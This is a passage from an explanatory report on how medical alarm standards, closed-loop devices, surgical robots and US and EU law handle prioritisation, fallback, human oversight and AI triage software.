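Under this table, an immediate but reversible injury has priority over a delayed death. That makes sense if staff can deal with both, just as treating the sickest first works when everybody will be treated soon. It works badly if the first problem keeps the nurse busy until the second can no longer be fixed. The 2012 amendment partly addresses this by recommending that a low-priority alarm move up a level if nobody checks the equipment in time.

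The table also leaves out probability, so an alarm that is right nine times in ten can get the same priority as one that is right once in ten. Under the explanatory notes, however, manufacturers should consider how reliable each alarm is. They should also assign the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and reserve high priority for the few problems that need a response within seconds or a couple of minutes. Many kinds of equipment need no high-priority alarms.

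Giving everything high priority would be dangerous because staff stop reacting when they hear too many alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. According to *A.1 General guidance*, another part of the explanatory notes, false and unhelpful alarms are the main reason staff disable alarms. Some staff set the limits so wide that the alarm never sounds. Over-triage causes similar harm in an emergency queue.

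BSI, the British standards body, explains in its summary *IEC 60601-1-8* that the standard does not specify which machines need alarms or assign a priority to any particular problem. *Clause 1* explains that the same rules cover simple home-care devices and complex life support, so the standards for each type of equipment set more detailed requirements. Where those standards set no priority, two manufacturers may rank the same mild hypoxemia differently. Manufacturers must publish their priorities in the instructions for use, so a hospital can at least compare them before it puts both machines in one unit.

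### Two patients and one nurse

Suppose one nurse is looking after two patients in intensive care. The patient in bed 1 has a loose breathing tube, which could cause brain damage within about three minutes. The patient in bed 2 has falling blood pressure, which could cause irreversible injury in about 15 minutes. Both alarms are high priority because the table puts immediate and prompt threats to life at the same level.

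Reconnecting the tube takes one minute and treating the blood pressure takes four. If the nurse starts with bed 1, both patients are safe after five minutes, but if the nurse starts with bed 2, the patient in bed 1 is injured before the nurse has finished. The alarm level alone does not show which order is right, so the nurse has to know what is wrong with each patient.

The standard allows software to rank alarms within one level. Subclause 6.2 suggests considering how far a measurement is outside its limit, how fast it is changing, how long the alarm has lasted and what other alarms are active. The software may also suppress lower-ranked alarms to avoid a burst of them from a single problem, such as a loose tube that affects airway pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen at once. Suppressing two of those three alarms does little harm if the nurse comes to the bed anyway, but suppressing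 one patient's alarm because another patient's ranks higher could hide an emergency.

Ranking by distance from the limit can also put a patient with more oxygen ahead of one with less. Suppose staff set one patient's low-oxygen limit at 88 percent because of chronic lung disease, and another's at 92 percent. If their readings fall to 80 and 82 percent, the first patient is 8 points below the limit and the second is 10 points below, so the second gets priority. This might be right, since the first patient is used to lower levels, but only if somebody chose both limits carefully.

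Many hospitals send alarms over a network to nurses' handsets. IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) describes how such a system responds when a pulse oximeter, the fingertip sensor that measures blood oxygen, detects a low level. The system sends the alarm to the nurse assigned to that patient. If the nurse declines it, the system passes it to a second nurse and may raise its priority. The second nurse accepts it, goes to the bed and adjusts the oxygen.

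This arrangement handles a conflict by finding someone else to respond, which works as long as somebody is free. If every nurse is busy, the system can make the alarm more urgent or notify more people, but it has no rule for choosing which patient goes without help. None of these IEC documents ranks one patient above another. The alarm's priority is only a guide to how quickly to respond, and the nurse makes the final judgment.

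A hospital could still introduce a priority rule without noticing, because the programmer who chose the order of the alarm list may have thought of it as screen design. If a nurse's handset lists high-priority alarms in order of arrival and the nurse works down the list, the hospital has adopted first come, first served. If the list puts the largest deviation first, the rule is closer to sickest first. Neither rule accounts for which patient would benefit most from the nurse's next five minutes.

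A nurse who relies on a handset also needs to know when it has stopped working. Under the 2020 amendment, a system meant to guarantee delivery must raise a technical alarm if communication fails. A system that cannot do this, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it to receive alarms.

### Safe design before alarms, and alarms before warnings

An alarm reduces a risk only if someone hears it, understands it and acts in time. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, therefore prefers other safeguards where they are possible. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes three steps:

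1. Make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur.
2. If that is impossible, add protective measures, such as barriers and alarms.
3. If the risk is still too high, give users information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

A machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas can suffocate the patient if it delivers a mixture with less oxygen than air. The best solution is a gas mixer that physically cannot go below 21 percent oxygen, the level in ordinary air. Next come protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic shut-off valve for the other gas. An instruction in the manual for staff to check the oxygen level comes last.

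After adding safeguards, the manufacturer has to estimate the remaining risk and check that the safeguards have not created new risks. An alarm that prevents one injury but distracts staff from others could fail this check. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the device's benefits outweigh it. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

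The order of safeguards also shows a limit of the alarm table. The standard defines an "immediate" danger as one that staff usually have no time to correct by hand, so the loudest alarm is used for the problems where an alarm is least likely to be enough. The standard addresses this in a footnote, which states that equipment that delivers treatment should, where practicable, have automatic mechanisms to prevent immediate death or irreversible injury that the equipment itself might cause.

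The same reasoning applies to AI that recommends a triage level. Telling nurses to check every recommendation is information for users, the weakest of the three kinds of safeguard. It would be safer to build the software so that it cannot recommend a low-urgency level for a patient with, say, dangerously low blood oxygen. But no design can prevent every error, so human checks are still necessary.

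ISO 14971 covers harm to patients, users and other people, so a manufacturer could count the delay to the next person in the queue as a risk of its triage software. But the standard is meant to keep each risk acceptable, and it has no method for weighing one patient's safety against another's.

### What the guidance adds for machine learning

In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the new document adds no requirements and keeps the ISO 14971 process. It lists extra things for manufacturers to consider at each step. BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2* mentions biased training data, software that becomes less accurate as patients or practices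 change, and models that keep learning once in use.

The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, lists three ways AI devices differ from others: they learn from data, their reasoning can be hard to explain, and they may act with little or no human involvement. Because an autonomous device can generate several possible treatments, select one and carry it out, the draft calls human oversight "critical".

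That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not fit easily with the order of safeguards. The more a device does by itself, the more its safety depends on a person who has less to do and may be paying less attention. A manufacturer should not assume that clinicians can take over well when it calculates the remaining risk.

One useful piece of advice in the draft is to set a model's performance standard before testing it, because the results may otherwise influence the standard. For a triage model, this would mean first fixing the acceptable rate of missed emergencies, so that a company that found a 7 percent miss rate could not then set the limit at 8 percent.

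The published guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. A hospital that wants to use a language model for triage can still ask the manufacturer to follow ISO 14971, but it cannot rely on ISO/TS 24971-2 to address the ways such models fail. Specific guidance would need to cover hazards such as a change in answer format or a single stigmatising word, either of which can alter a model's recommendation.

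### How a machine adjusts treatment by itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides a closed-loop device into three parts. A sensor measures something about the patient, a control algorithm compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator delivers more or less treatment. In a ventilator that controls oxygen, these could be a pulse oximeter, a computer and a valve that mixes oxygen with air.

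A very simple algorithm would use the rule

new oxygen setting = old setting + *k* × (target − reading)

where *k* determines how strongly the machine reacts. Suppose the target blood oxygen is 94 percent, the reading is 90 percent, the ventilator is delivering 40 percent oxygen and *k* is 1. The machine raises the oxygen to 44 percent, waits for a new reading and calculates again.

The wait matters because blood oxygen takes time to respond. If the machine recalculates three times before the reading changes, it raises the setting to 44, then 48, then 52 percent. If 44 percent would have been enough, the patient now gets too much. The machine then cuts the oxygen, possibly too far, and can end up swinging between too much and too little. FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limiting how fast the treatment can change and accounting for delivered treatment that the body has not yet responded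 to.

The sensor can also be wrong. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in arterial blood from light passing through the skin, and it can be less accurate when oxygen is low. If it reads 94 percent when the true value is 90, a machine set to maintain 94 will keep the patient at 90 and appear to work correctly. The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for a nurse to read may not be accurate enough to control a machine.

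Anaesthesia is harder to automate. A sensor measures electrical activity in the brain, an algorithm estimates how deeply the patient is unconscious, and a pump adjusts the drug. Other drugs can distort the signal, and so can the electric tools surgeons use to seal blood vessels. The anaesthetic also lowers blood pressure. If a second loop controls blood pressure with another drug, each loop disturbs the other. When the first gives more anaesthetic, the second gives more of its own drug to bring the pressure back up. Both loops may meet their targets while the patient receives unusually high doses of both drugs. The FDA asks manufacturers to study such interactions but does not set a general order of priority between the two targets.

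A closed-loop device can hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a patient's lungs are failing and the ventilator gradually raises the oxygen from 40 to 80 percent. Blood oxygen stays at 94 percent, so the monitor never sounds an alarm. Under manual control, a nurse would have noticed the low readings or the need to keep turning up the oxygen. The FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it has been giving, with an alarm if necessary. Here, an alarm at 60 percent oxygen would alert staff while the ventilator could still give more.

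The main international standard for these devices is IEC 60601-1-10, and FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method. The standard covers how manufacturers should specify the machine's response, test it against disturbances, log what it does and design the fallback mode the device enters when it detects a fault. FDA's guidance is not legally binding and contains little about machine learning. Manufacturers who use machine learning to design a controller should describe the model, its training and the patients whose data they used, and discuss their plans with the agency.

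### Why switching off is not a safe state

The safest response to a fault in a medical device depends on the treatment and on how quickly the patient would suffer without it. Switching off a ventilator, unlike switching off a power saw, creates a danger because the patient may be unable to breathe.

| Treatment | If the machine stops | If it keeps its last setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator breaths | Brain injury or death within minutes | Usually tolerable for a while |
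| Anaesthetic during surgery | The patient may wake up | The dose may become too high |
| Drug that raises blood pressure | Blood pressure may collapse | Blood pressure may rise too far |
| Insulin | Blood sugar rises over hours | Blood sugar may fall dangerously low |

For three of these four, an abrupt stop can be worse than an imperfect dose. Insulin is the exception, because a short interruption is usually less dangerous than too much insulin.

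The FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device whose sensor comes loose during treatment. The device can stop adjusting the dose, continue at a predetermined level and notify staff. This is called open-loop operation because the patient's response no longer affects the treatment.

Continuing at the last setting would be simpler, but it can prolong an error. Suppose a brain sensor is slipping off and the signal wrongly suggests that the patient is waking. The algorithm increases the anaesthetic for two minutes before it detects the fault. If the pump then holds its last rate, the overdose continues. Returning to a dose from when the signal was reliable would be safer, as long as the patient's condition has not changed much since.

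The fallback mode also has to last until somebody arrives. Suppose a ventilator fault would injure the patient after three minutes without breaths. If the alarm sounds after 10 seconds and the nurse takes 60 seconds to reach the bed, 45 seconds to find the problem and 30 seconds to start ventilating by hand, the patient goes without breaths for 145 seconds, which leaves a margin of 35 seconds. If the nurse takes two minutes to arrive, the total is 205 seconds, which is too long. FDA tells manufacturers to consider users' reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to test whether users can do what the fallback mode requires.

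Several machines may fail together, for example because of a faulty software update. Suppose 12 ventilators enter fallback mode at once in a unit with four available nurses, and each needs five minutes of a nurse's time. The last four patients wait ten minutes for help. A fallback mode that is safe for only five minutes would be adequate if one ventilator failed, but dangerous in this case. The nurses would also have to choose which patients to help first, even though the unit has a ventilator for everyone. A hospital could reduce the danger by updating a few machines at a time.

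### What a device should do when someone tells it to stop

A clinician who presses "stop" may want the machine to stop making decisions, or may want it to stop the treatment. On a life-support device, these should be separate commands.

The first command should take effect at once. The machine stops adjusting the treatment, continues at a known level and shows the clinician that level. The FDA recommends that it also report how much drug it has given, the recent vital signs and why it changed mode. A clinician who takes over without this information might repeat a dose the patient has just received. If the clinician later restarts automatic control, the device should prompt them for the treatment they gave in the meantime.

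The second command is more dangerous, but a device must still allow it. If a fire starts in a patient's airway during surgery, the team has to cut off the oxygen immediately. A ventilator that kept running because the patient depended on it would feed the fire. A sensible design would require a deliberate action, such as holding down a separate button, warn that treatment is about to end, and then stop. Under FDA's principle, a device in fallback mode should not get in the way of a user who is trying to take over safely.

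Handover is complete only when someone has accepted responsibility. The alarm standard already provides a way to record this for networked alarms. A nurse can accept or reject responsibility, and the system treats the lack of a reply as a third state in which nobody is responding. A closed-loop device could work the same way, continuing its fallback treatment until a clinician accepted control. If nobody replied, it would sound a louder alarm and call somebody else. A clinician's explicit command to stop treatment would still override the fallback.

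The FDA recommends logging every change of mode, the device's adjustments and the clinicians' interventions. If a patient dies, investigators can tell from the log whether the machine stopped, somebody stopped it, or it kept working correctly and the patient died of the illness. A hospital also needs to know this if it later uses the records to train software that predicts survival.

### What the trials measure

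Closed-loop devices usually keep patients closer to a target than staff do by hand, as the four-hospital trial of automatic oxygen control found. *Titration of Propofol for Anesthetic Induction and Maintenance Guided by the Bispectral Index* (Liu, Chazot and colleagues, 2006) reports similar results for anaesthesia. The trial randomly assigned 164 surgical patients to automatic or manual control of the anaesthetic propofol. The target range was 40 to 60 on the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates depth of unconsciousness from brain activity. Patients spent 89 percent of the time in that range under automatic control and 70 percent under manual control.

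This large difference is good evidence that the controller works under normal conditions. It is weaker evidence that patients do better, because brief periods slightly outside the range may do no harm. The comparison also favours the machine because it can make small adjustments constantly, while an anaesthetist has other things to do. But relieving the anaesthetist of that work is one of the main reasons to use the machine.

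Trials of this size reveal little about rare failures. Under the statistical rule also used for forecasts of death, ruling out a rate of dangerous faults above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no such fault. Manufacturers therefore also have to create faults deliberately. The FDA suggests tests with computer models of patients, real hardware connected to a simulated patient, and animals where other methods cannot answer the question. These tests can repeat a loose sensor or a failed pump many times, but they can include only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

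### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots make far fewer decisions than an automatic ventilator. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used a five-level scale to classify 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. At level 1, the robot assists while the surgeon stays in control. At level 2, it carries out a specific task that the surgeon has started. At level 3, it proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves, and at level 4 it makes decisions under a surgeon's supervision. A level 5 robot would operate without a human. Of the 49 robots, 86 percent were at level 1 and only 6 percent were at level 3.

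Experimental robots can do more. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Johns Hopkins University robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of people performing it. One part of its software uses camera images to choose the next step, which it puts into words, and another part turns those words into movements. Working without human help on eight gallbladders from pigs, the robot completed 17 steps on each, including placing clips on the duct and artery and cutting between the clips. It corrected some of its own mistakes but was slower than an experienced surgeon.

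Eight successes out of eight is impressive for such a complicated task, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31 percent. The organs were also outside the body, so there was no bleeding or breathing, and no patient to harm if the robot stopped halfway.

An emergency stop in surgery is difficult because the robot may be halfway through an action. If it is only moving a camera, it can freeze. If it is holding tissue, freezing may cause a tear when the patient breathes or moves. If it has half closed a clip on an artery, letting go could cause bleeding, while finishing the movement might clip the wrong structure. Cutting the power may do any of these things, depending on whether the instruments lock or go slack. Designers therefore need to define a safe stop for each step of the operation, and a robot should not begin a step without one.

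Taking over from a robot also requires more of the human than taking over from a ventilator. A nurse can ventilate almost any patient with the same hand-squeezed bag. A surgeon has to know where the instruments are, what the robot has already cut and what it was about to do. If the surgeon has been watching closely, working this out may take seconds. If the robot fails while bleeding obscures the camera, the surgeon may have to open the abdomen, which requires the right instruments and staff to be in the room already.

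Only one controller should move an instrument at a time, and everyone in the room should be able to see which controller is active. Otherwise the surgeon may assume the robot is holding a blood vessel closed when it has already handed back control. To prevent the same confusion in closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends clearly displaying the current mode and every change. That guidance was not written for surgical robots, but the principle applies to them too, so the robot should hold its position until the surgeon has taken control of that instrument, unless the surgeon orders it to let go.

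The need for supervision also limits how many operations one surgeon can oversee. Suppose a surgeon supervises two robots, and each needs help at random times for an average of three minutes an hour. Each needs help 5 percent of the time, so both will need it at once about 0.25 percent of the time, or around nine seconds an hour. Over 1,000 hours of paired operations, that comes to about two and a half hours in which one patient has to wait. Before allowing this, a hospital would need either a second surgeon on call or robots that can hold safely at every step until the first surgeon is free.

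## What does the law require of AI that sorts patients?

The manufacturer of a medical device such as a ventilator must satisfy a regulator before selling it. A program that suggests a triage level is harder to classify. US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, while the European Union (EU) lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses of AI.

### The US exemption for decision support

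Under an exemption Congress created in 2016, software that meets four criteria is not a medical device, so its maker does not need FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products FDA intends to regulate.

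The table applies the criteria to a triage tool like the one that nurses in three US emergency departments used.

| To be exempt, software must | A tool that recommends a triage level |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Passes if it uses vital signs taken once on arrival |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes |
| Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Doubtful, because it gives a single answer |
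| Let the professional review the basis for its advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Fails, because triage is urgent |

A tool that also tracked a waiting patient's pulse and oxygen level every hour would fail the first criterion as well, because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern.

The third result is doubtful because FDA still objects to software that issues a specific diagnosis or directive. Since January, however, it has not intended to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy might cover a recommendation for a patient who clearly belongs in level 1, but not for one on the border between levels 2 and 3.

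FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, which patients' data it relies on and how it performed in tests. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing blood test. A triage tool that does this could still fail the criterion, because FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the information.

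Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so the triage tool remains a device. It can still be sold, but FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify, although FDA leaves some low-risk products alone under other policies.

A program that applied the Pittsburgh ventilator score would be harder to classify. The triage officer could check the arithmetic by hand and would usually have time to. But FDA would probably consider a decision about life support critical and time-sensitive, though none of its examples covers a crisis protocol.

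### Urgency still matters

According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the head of FDA presented the 6 January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA had not asked for public comments first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The 29 January version deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, so a developer could easily conclude that urgency no longer makes software a device.

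That conclusion is wrong because the section on independent review still excludes software meant for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision". FDA describes the deletion as a minor correction affecting two pages, and Covington finds no fundamental deregulatory shift in the January revision.

FDA's paired examples show where urgency makes the difference.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
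|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

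The heart example changes only the time frame, but the transplant example also changes the data, so it is weaker evidence that urgency alone matters.

Other examples are even closer to triage. One program reads a radiologist's written findings, not the scan itself, and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Another looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. The FDA regards both as medical devices.

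FDA justifies this partly by automation bias, which it expects to increase when staff have no time to consider other information. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA cites only one article, from 2004. One old article is weak evidence of how clinicians behave. But the statutory test is whether the professional can review the basis of a recommendation, and a nurse with a minute or two per patient can't study how a model was tested, whether or not they tend to trust machines.

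### A hospital's duty not to discriminate

FDA's rules apply mainly to the software's maker. A hospital that uses the software has separate duties under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including paper scoring sheets and AI models. It also covers software that is not regulated as a medical device.

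The rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each of those tools, the hospital must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The emergency department tool in the table uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to examine it. The rule does not ban either input. Age can help predict who is seriously ill, and removing it could make the tool less accurate for older patients. A hospital might instead compare how often the tool misses emergencies in older and younger patients, and adjust the thresholds if the difference is large.

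The duty to search for risky tools does not cover all of them. For example, some language models gave lower priority to patients labeled "frequent user" in emergency records. Frequent use is not one of the six characteristics, so a list of inputs would not reveal this risk. The general ban on discrimination might still apply if the label disadvantaged disabled people, but the hospital would have to check the tool's results for that effect.

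Hospitals have had to meet both requirements since May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but it left the duties on decision tools in force.

### Why the EU classes emergency triage as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers emergency patient triage systems and AI that evaluates emergency calls, sends out emergency services or sets their priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that these systems affect people's lives and health in critical situations.

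Read literally, point 5(d) covers AI that sets priorities in "dispatching" triage systems, but nobody dispatches a triage system. The Commission makes the meaning clearer with examples, including software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment, and a chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help.

Point 5(d) does not cover software that only transcribes emergency calls or schedules medical appointments. It also does not cover software that estimates how long patients will take to heal, for managing rooms and beds. In a full hospital, such an estimate could affect who gets the next bed, but classification depends on the maker's intended purpose. The same software would probably be high-risk if the maker sold it for choosing which emergency patients to admit.

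A maker can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission would exempt a display that shows a commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures, because it does not evaluate the casualties. If the display also coloured them by urgency, that reason would no longer apply. A maker cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health, so a model that scores each patient's risk would have difficulty qualifying.

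A company also could not avoid the rules by selling the software as separate modules meant to work together. If one program predicts each patient's risk and another uses those predictions to rank the patients, the Commission would assess them together.

A company also cannot avoid these requirements just by having a human approve each recommendation, since human oversight is itself one of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. In the United States, by contrast, software can be exempt from device rules if a clinician is able to review its advice.

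### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. In any particular case, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

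Switching off triage software is unsafe if its ranked list is the only record of who is waiting, because the nurse is left without a queue. A safer design would keep the list of patients and the levels that nurses have confirmed, and let staff continue with their usual triage scale.

Article 26 places duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A nurse who can change a patient's triage level in the software but needs a manager's permission to do so would probably not have that authority.

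Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to intervene, but it doesn't require anyone to check every recommendation. It sets no minimum time per patient or maximum number of patients per overseer. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for triage, where a second check on every patient would delay treatment.

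### Two routes and two dates

Most AI that assesses how ill someone is will also be a medical device. Under EU device law, most such software needs a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that needing this review also makes a device high-risk under the AI Act. The device's maker must then comply with both laws, although one assessment can cover both.

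The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

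The delay applies to Articles 14 and 26. A simple program that sorts an emergency queue without assessing patients would have to comply eight months before a medical device that predicts who is about to die, even though the device could do more harm if it were wrong.

Makers of triage devices may, however, have to comply before August 2028. The European Commission's draft guidelines place triage systems that are devices on the product route and other triage systems on the Annex III route. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke concludes from the same draft that both routes apply to a triage device at the same time. Where a product falls under both, the Omnibus requires the maker to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but this rule does not settle which date applies.

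The Commission's text supports its own division fairly clearly, but it is a draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026 and would not bind a court. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). This keeps hospitals from suddenly losing software they depend on. It also gives makers a reason to leave old designs alone, even though prediction models need updating as patients and treatments change.

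### Should medical devices leave the AI Act?

A second reform could exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device regulations, mainly to make approval cheaper and faster. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission writes AI requirements into the law for each type of product.

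The device industry wanted the Omnibus to move medical devices out of Section A, and the European Parliament had supported this. The final agreement moved only machinery, so devices stayed in Section A. However, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers can skip the matching AI Act requirement.

Supporters of the larger reform say makers must now satisfy two overlapping laws. DIHK (2026), the German chambers of commerce, argues that the AI Act adds complexity for device software. VDGH, which represents German makers of diagnostic tests, wants AI rules handled within the device regulations. Their case is strongest for risk management, technical documentation and quality systems, which both laws require. Duplicate paperwork in these areas costs money and may delay useful products without making patients safer.

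In its July 2026 statement, the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) supports the reform's general aims but opposes this part. It points out that device law has no concept of a deployer. If Article 26 stopped applying, hospitals would lose their explicit duties to organise human oversight, check the data they enter, monitor the system and report incidents. These duties do not duplicate device law, which contains no equivalent.

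The association also objects that the Commission would only have to "take into account" the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes the new device requirements. That would allow weaker rules. The association wants the Commission to adopt the AI Act's requirements in full, and wants the regulation itself to name human oversight and hospitals' duties. It adds that the change should not take effect before the replacement rules do, or there could be a period with neither set of rules in force.

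The Omnibus partly avoided these problems for machinery. It requires the Commission to write the AI Act's main requirements into machinery law, where they must apply by 2 August 2028. But the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so copying the machinery solution would close the gap in time but would not preserve hospitals' duties.

The Commission's existing, narrower power looks better suited to the problem. It covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can use it to relieve makers of duplicated requirements but not to remove the duties in Article 26. The Commission must also keep overall protection the same. Makers would still have to work with two laws, and how much relief they get would depend on how many overlaps the Commission recognises.

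The larger reform could also mean that a triage program that predicts each patient's risk, as a medical device, no longer has to meet Article 14 directly. Oddly, less powerful software that sorts patients without assessing them would stay fully under the AI Act because of Annex III.

The EU was still discussing the proposal on 30 September 2026. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that, as health ministers gathered for a meeting, the German association of technical inspection companies warned against letting the device reform take devices out of the Act. Some of the association's members earn money by certifying devices, and manufacturers would save money under simpler rules, so both sides have a financial interest in the outcome.

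### Who comes first?

None of these laws specifies which of two patients a hospital should treat first. The "prioritized" lists that FDA often mentions are lists of treatments or tests for one patient, and the exemption also concerns decisions about an individual patient. In FDA's lung transplant example, a forecast helps a patient and a doctor plan, while the US lung allocation score uses a similar forecast to help decide who gets the lungs. FDA does not discuss whether using a forecast to rank people would change how it regulates the software.

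The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and makes their developers address discrimination, but many different priority rules could meet those requirements. Among the four patients who needed one ventilator, a sickest-first program would choose C and one that saves the most lives would choose B. Both programs could be accurate, allow a doctor to override them and ignore every protected characteristic. Discrimination law might rule out a third program that favoured the youngest, but it would not determine whether B or C should get the ventilator.

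Germany's section 5c, now void, contained a priority rule. The EU could not easily replace it, because EU treaties leave the allocation of health resources to member states. The FDA judges whether a product is safe and effective, and has no special authority to decide whether life-years should count. This leaves the choice to states, hospitals and professional bodies, or to the software's maker if none of them acts.

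The AI Act could at least make some of these choices visible. Before using most systems listed in Annex III, a public hospital must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected and how they might be harmed. A patient seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can also ask the hospital to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Someone left waiting behind a less urgent case could use this right to find out why. Neither provision covers software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so if the Commission's division of the two routes stands, patients would have no right under the Act to an explanation of decisions based on tools that predict how ill they are.

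## Where should a human decide, and can that human check the machine?

The EU's AI Act will require that someone be able to override a high-risk triage system, but it leaves hospitals to decide where human judgment is most useful. There are five places where a person could decide. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Where a human decides | Time it takes | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
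|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the priority rule | Weeks or months, before a shortage | An unfair or ambiguous rule | Wrong facts about one patient |
| Approving each decision | Minutes per patient | Advice that does not fit the patient in the room | Small errors spread over many patients |
| Stepping in on exceptions | Minutes, for a few patients | Mistakes in unusual or doubtful cases | Mistakes that look routine |
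| Hearing appeals | About an hour for a ventilator, longer for a transplant list | Wrong facts, or a rule that staff misapplied | Mistakes that patients do not know about |
| Auditing results | Months of records | Bias, poor calibration, a bad threshold | One-off mistakes |

A doctor who checked every UK liver offer could not have corrected the five-year limit, because each score followed the formula. The time to object was when NHS Blood and Transplant chose the rule. A patient group did, but its objection did not change the rule.

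Approving each decision takes the most staff time. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, spending one extra minute per patient to check the software takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of nursing time a day. In that minute, a nurse might notice that the patient looks grey, or that somebody typed a pulse of 70 instead of 170. But if the model slightly underestimates risk in older women, the nurse can't detect it by checking one patient at a time, because the error shows only across hundreds of patients.

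Having a human step in only for exceptions saves most of that time, but a person or program has to pick them out. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) tested a second program that hides a first program's doubtful predictions about emergency triage and discharge. It found that this can improve the joint performance of humans and AI, but the clinicians were simulated, and real ones may be less predictable. Under one rule, the simulated clinicians accepted every prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and one in five predictions for everyone else.

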